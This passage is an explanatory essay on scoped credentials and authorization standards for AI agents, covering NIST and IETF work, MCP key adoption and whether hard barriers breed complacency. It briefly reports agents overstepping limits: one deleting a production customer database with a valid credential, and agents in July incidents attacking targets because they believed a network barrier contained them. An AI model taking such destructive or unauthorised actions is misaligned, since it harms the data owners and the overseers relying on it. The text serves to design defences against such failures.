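A special syringe is useless without a needle that fits it. A company that owns both the agent and the database can build both matching parts itself, and it can set up a separate test account faster than a hospital can order samples. This is harder when the agent works on other people's systems, because the agent's software has to request a narrow credential, an authorization server has to issue it, and the receiving service has to check it. If any of these steps is missing, the protection fails or the agent can't connect.

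Agent makers and services can each take some steps alone. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Such controls can restrict the agents that run on them, but not agents from makers that don't use such a platform. A service can refuse broad keys, though it may lose customers whose software can't obtain narrow ones.

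The technical parts already exist. NIST says companies can use tightly scoped, audience-restricted tokens today, and it points to an OAuth extension that lets a program request much more specific permissions than the usual broad categories. Adoption seems to be the problem. IAMDevBox, in *IETF AIMS*, reports that in an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and come from a blog, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

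Forcing functions are even harder to apply to consumers' agents. According to NIST, a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the two share a password. If the business mistakes an agent for a person, it can't apply its rules for agents.

NIST's own work is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew over 600 formal responses. NIST launched a wider programme the same month, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). It has since published posts on agent identity,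 including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, and plans further guidance. It has finished one relevant document, the guidelines on protecting access tokens released in September (NIST, 2026), but these cover tokens in general.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has more proposals than it can easily sort. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of autumn meetings at which the OAuth group asked whether its old assumptions still hold for agents. She cautions that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard. By December, two independent proposals had the same name, AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan,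 2026) is a guide to both. Das's draft will expire in February 2027 unless he renews it.

A third effort, AIMS, has gone further and now belongs to an IETF working group. An early version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), set out to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by people involved in the draft, says that the field has enough standards but an "assembly gap". If they are right, agents could get their connectors much sooner than NHS hospitals, which had to wait years for anyone to settle on a shape. The OpenID Foundation (2026) was less confident in its March reply to NIST, which described a mismatch between the fine-grained control that users and agents expect and what organisations have put in place.

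Much of this work concerns identity: which agent is calling and on whose behalf. A good permission check needs that information, but it wouldn't have protected the customer database in the opening example. The production system could have identified the agent and its owner correctly and still carried out the deletion, because the credential was valid there. A credential that worked only on the test copy would have prevented the error.

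The Model Context Protocol's audience check restricts which server accepts a token, but not what that server then does. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that the protocol has no standard way to express the purpose of a single call, the source of an argument, or permissions that an agent must not combine. Each company has to invent its own rules for these, and two companies' rules may be incompatible, as the early spinal connectors were.

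The medical history also suggests that a voluntary standard may not be enough. Some manufacturers ignored the 1996 American recommendation, and British hospitals switched only after repeated instructions from the health service that ran them. No single buyer has that much power over agent software, but a large bank or government department could still refuse to buy tools that work only with keys that grant broad access.

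### Whether barriers breed complacency

People who trust a barrier may stop paying attention. The Japanese gas fittings had a reputation for being foolproof, which may be one reason nobody was looking for a missing part. An engineer who knows that an agent can't reach production may stop reading its commands, and then not notice when it empties the wrong test copy. The agent's developer may also put less effort into training it to be careful.

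One reply is that attention was not preventing much anyway. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. NIST warns that agents which ask for approval too often teach people to click "allow" by reflex, and compares this with attackers who send login requests to a phone until the owner accepts one. This carelessness comes from safeguards that depend on attention. A server that refuses a credential does so just as reliably on the thousandth attempt, even if people have stopped watching. If barriers handle most routine refusals, people may even look harder at the few decisions left to them. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in people who supervise agents, so the size of the problem is a guess.

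The objection is more serious when the agent is the one that becomes complacent. In the July incidents, the agents were more willing to attack because they believed in a network barrier that didn't exist. Developers can avoid this by stating the permitted targets separately, so that the agent doesn't treat everything it can reach as permitted. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both a strict list of allowed network addresses and instructions that spell out the limits of the task. A developer could also tell the agent to stop and report a network fault if it can reach anything outside the list.
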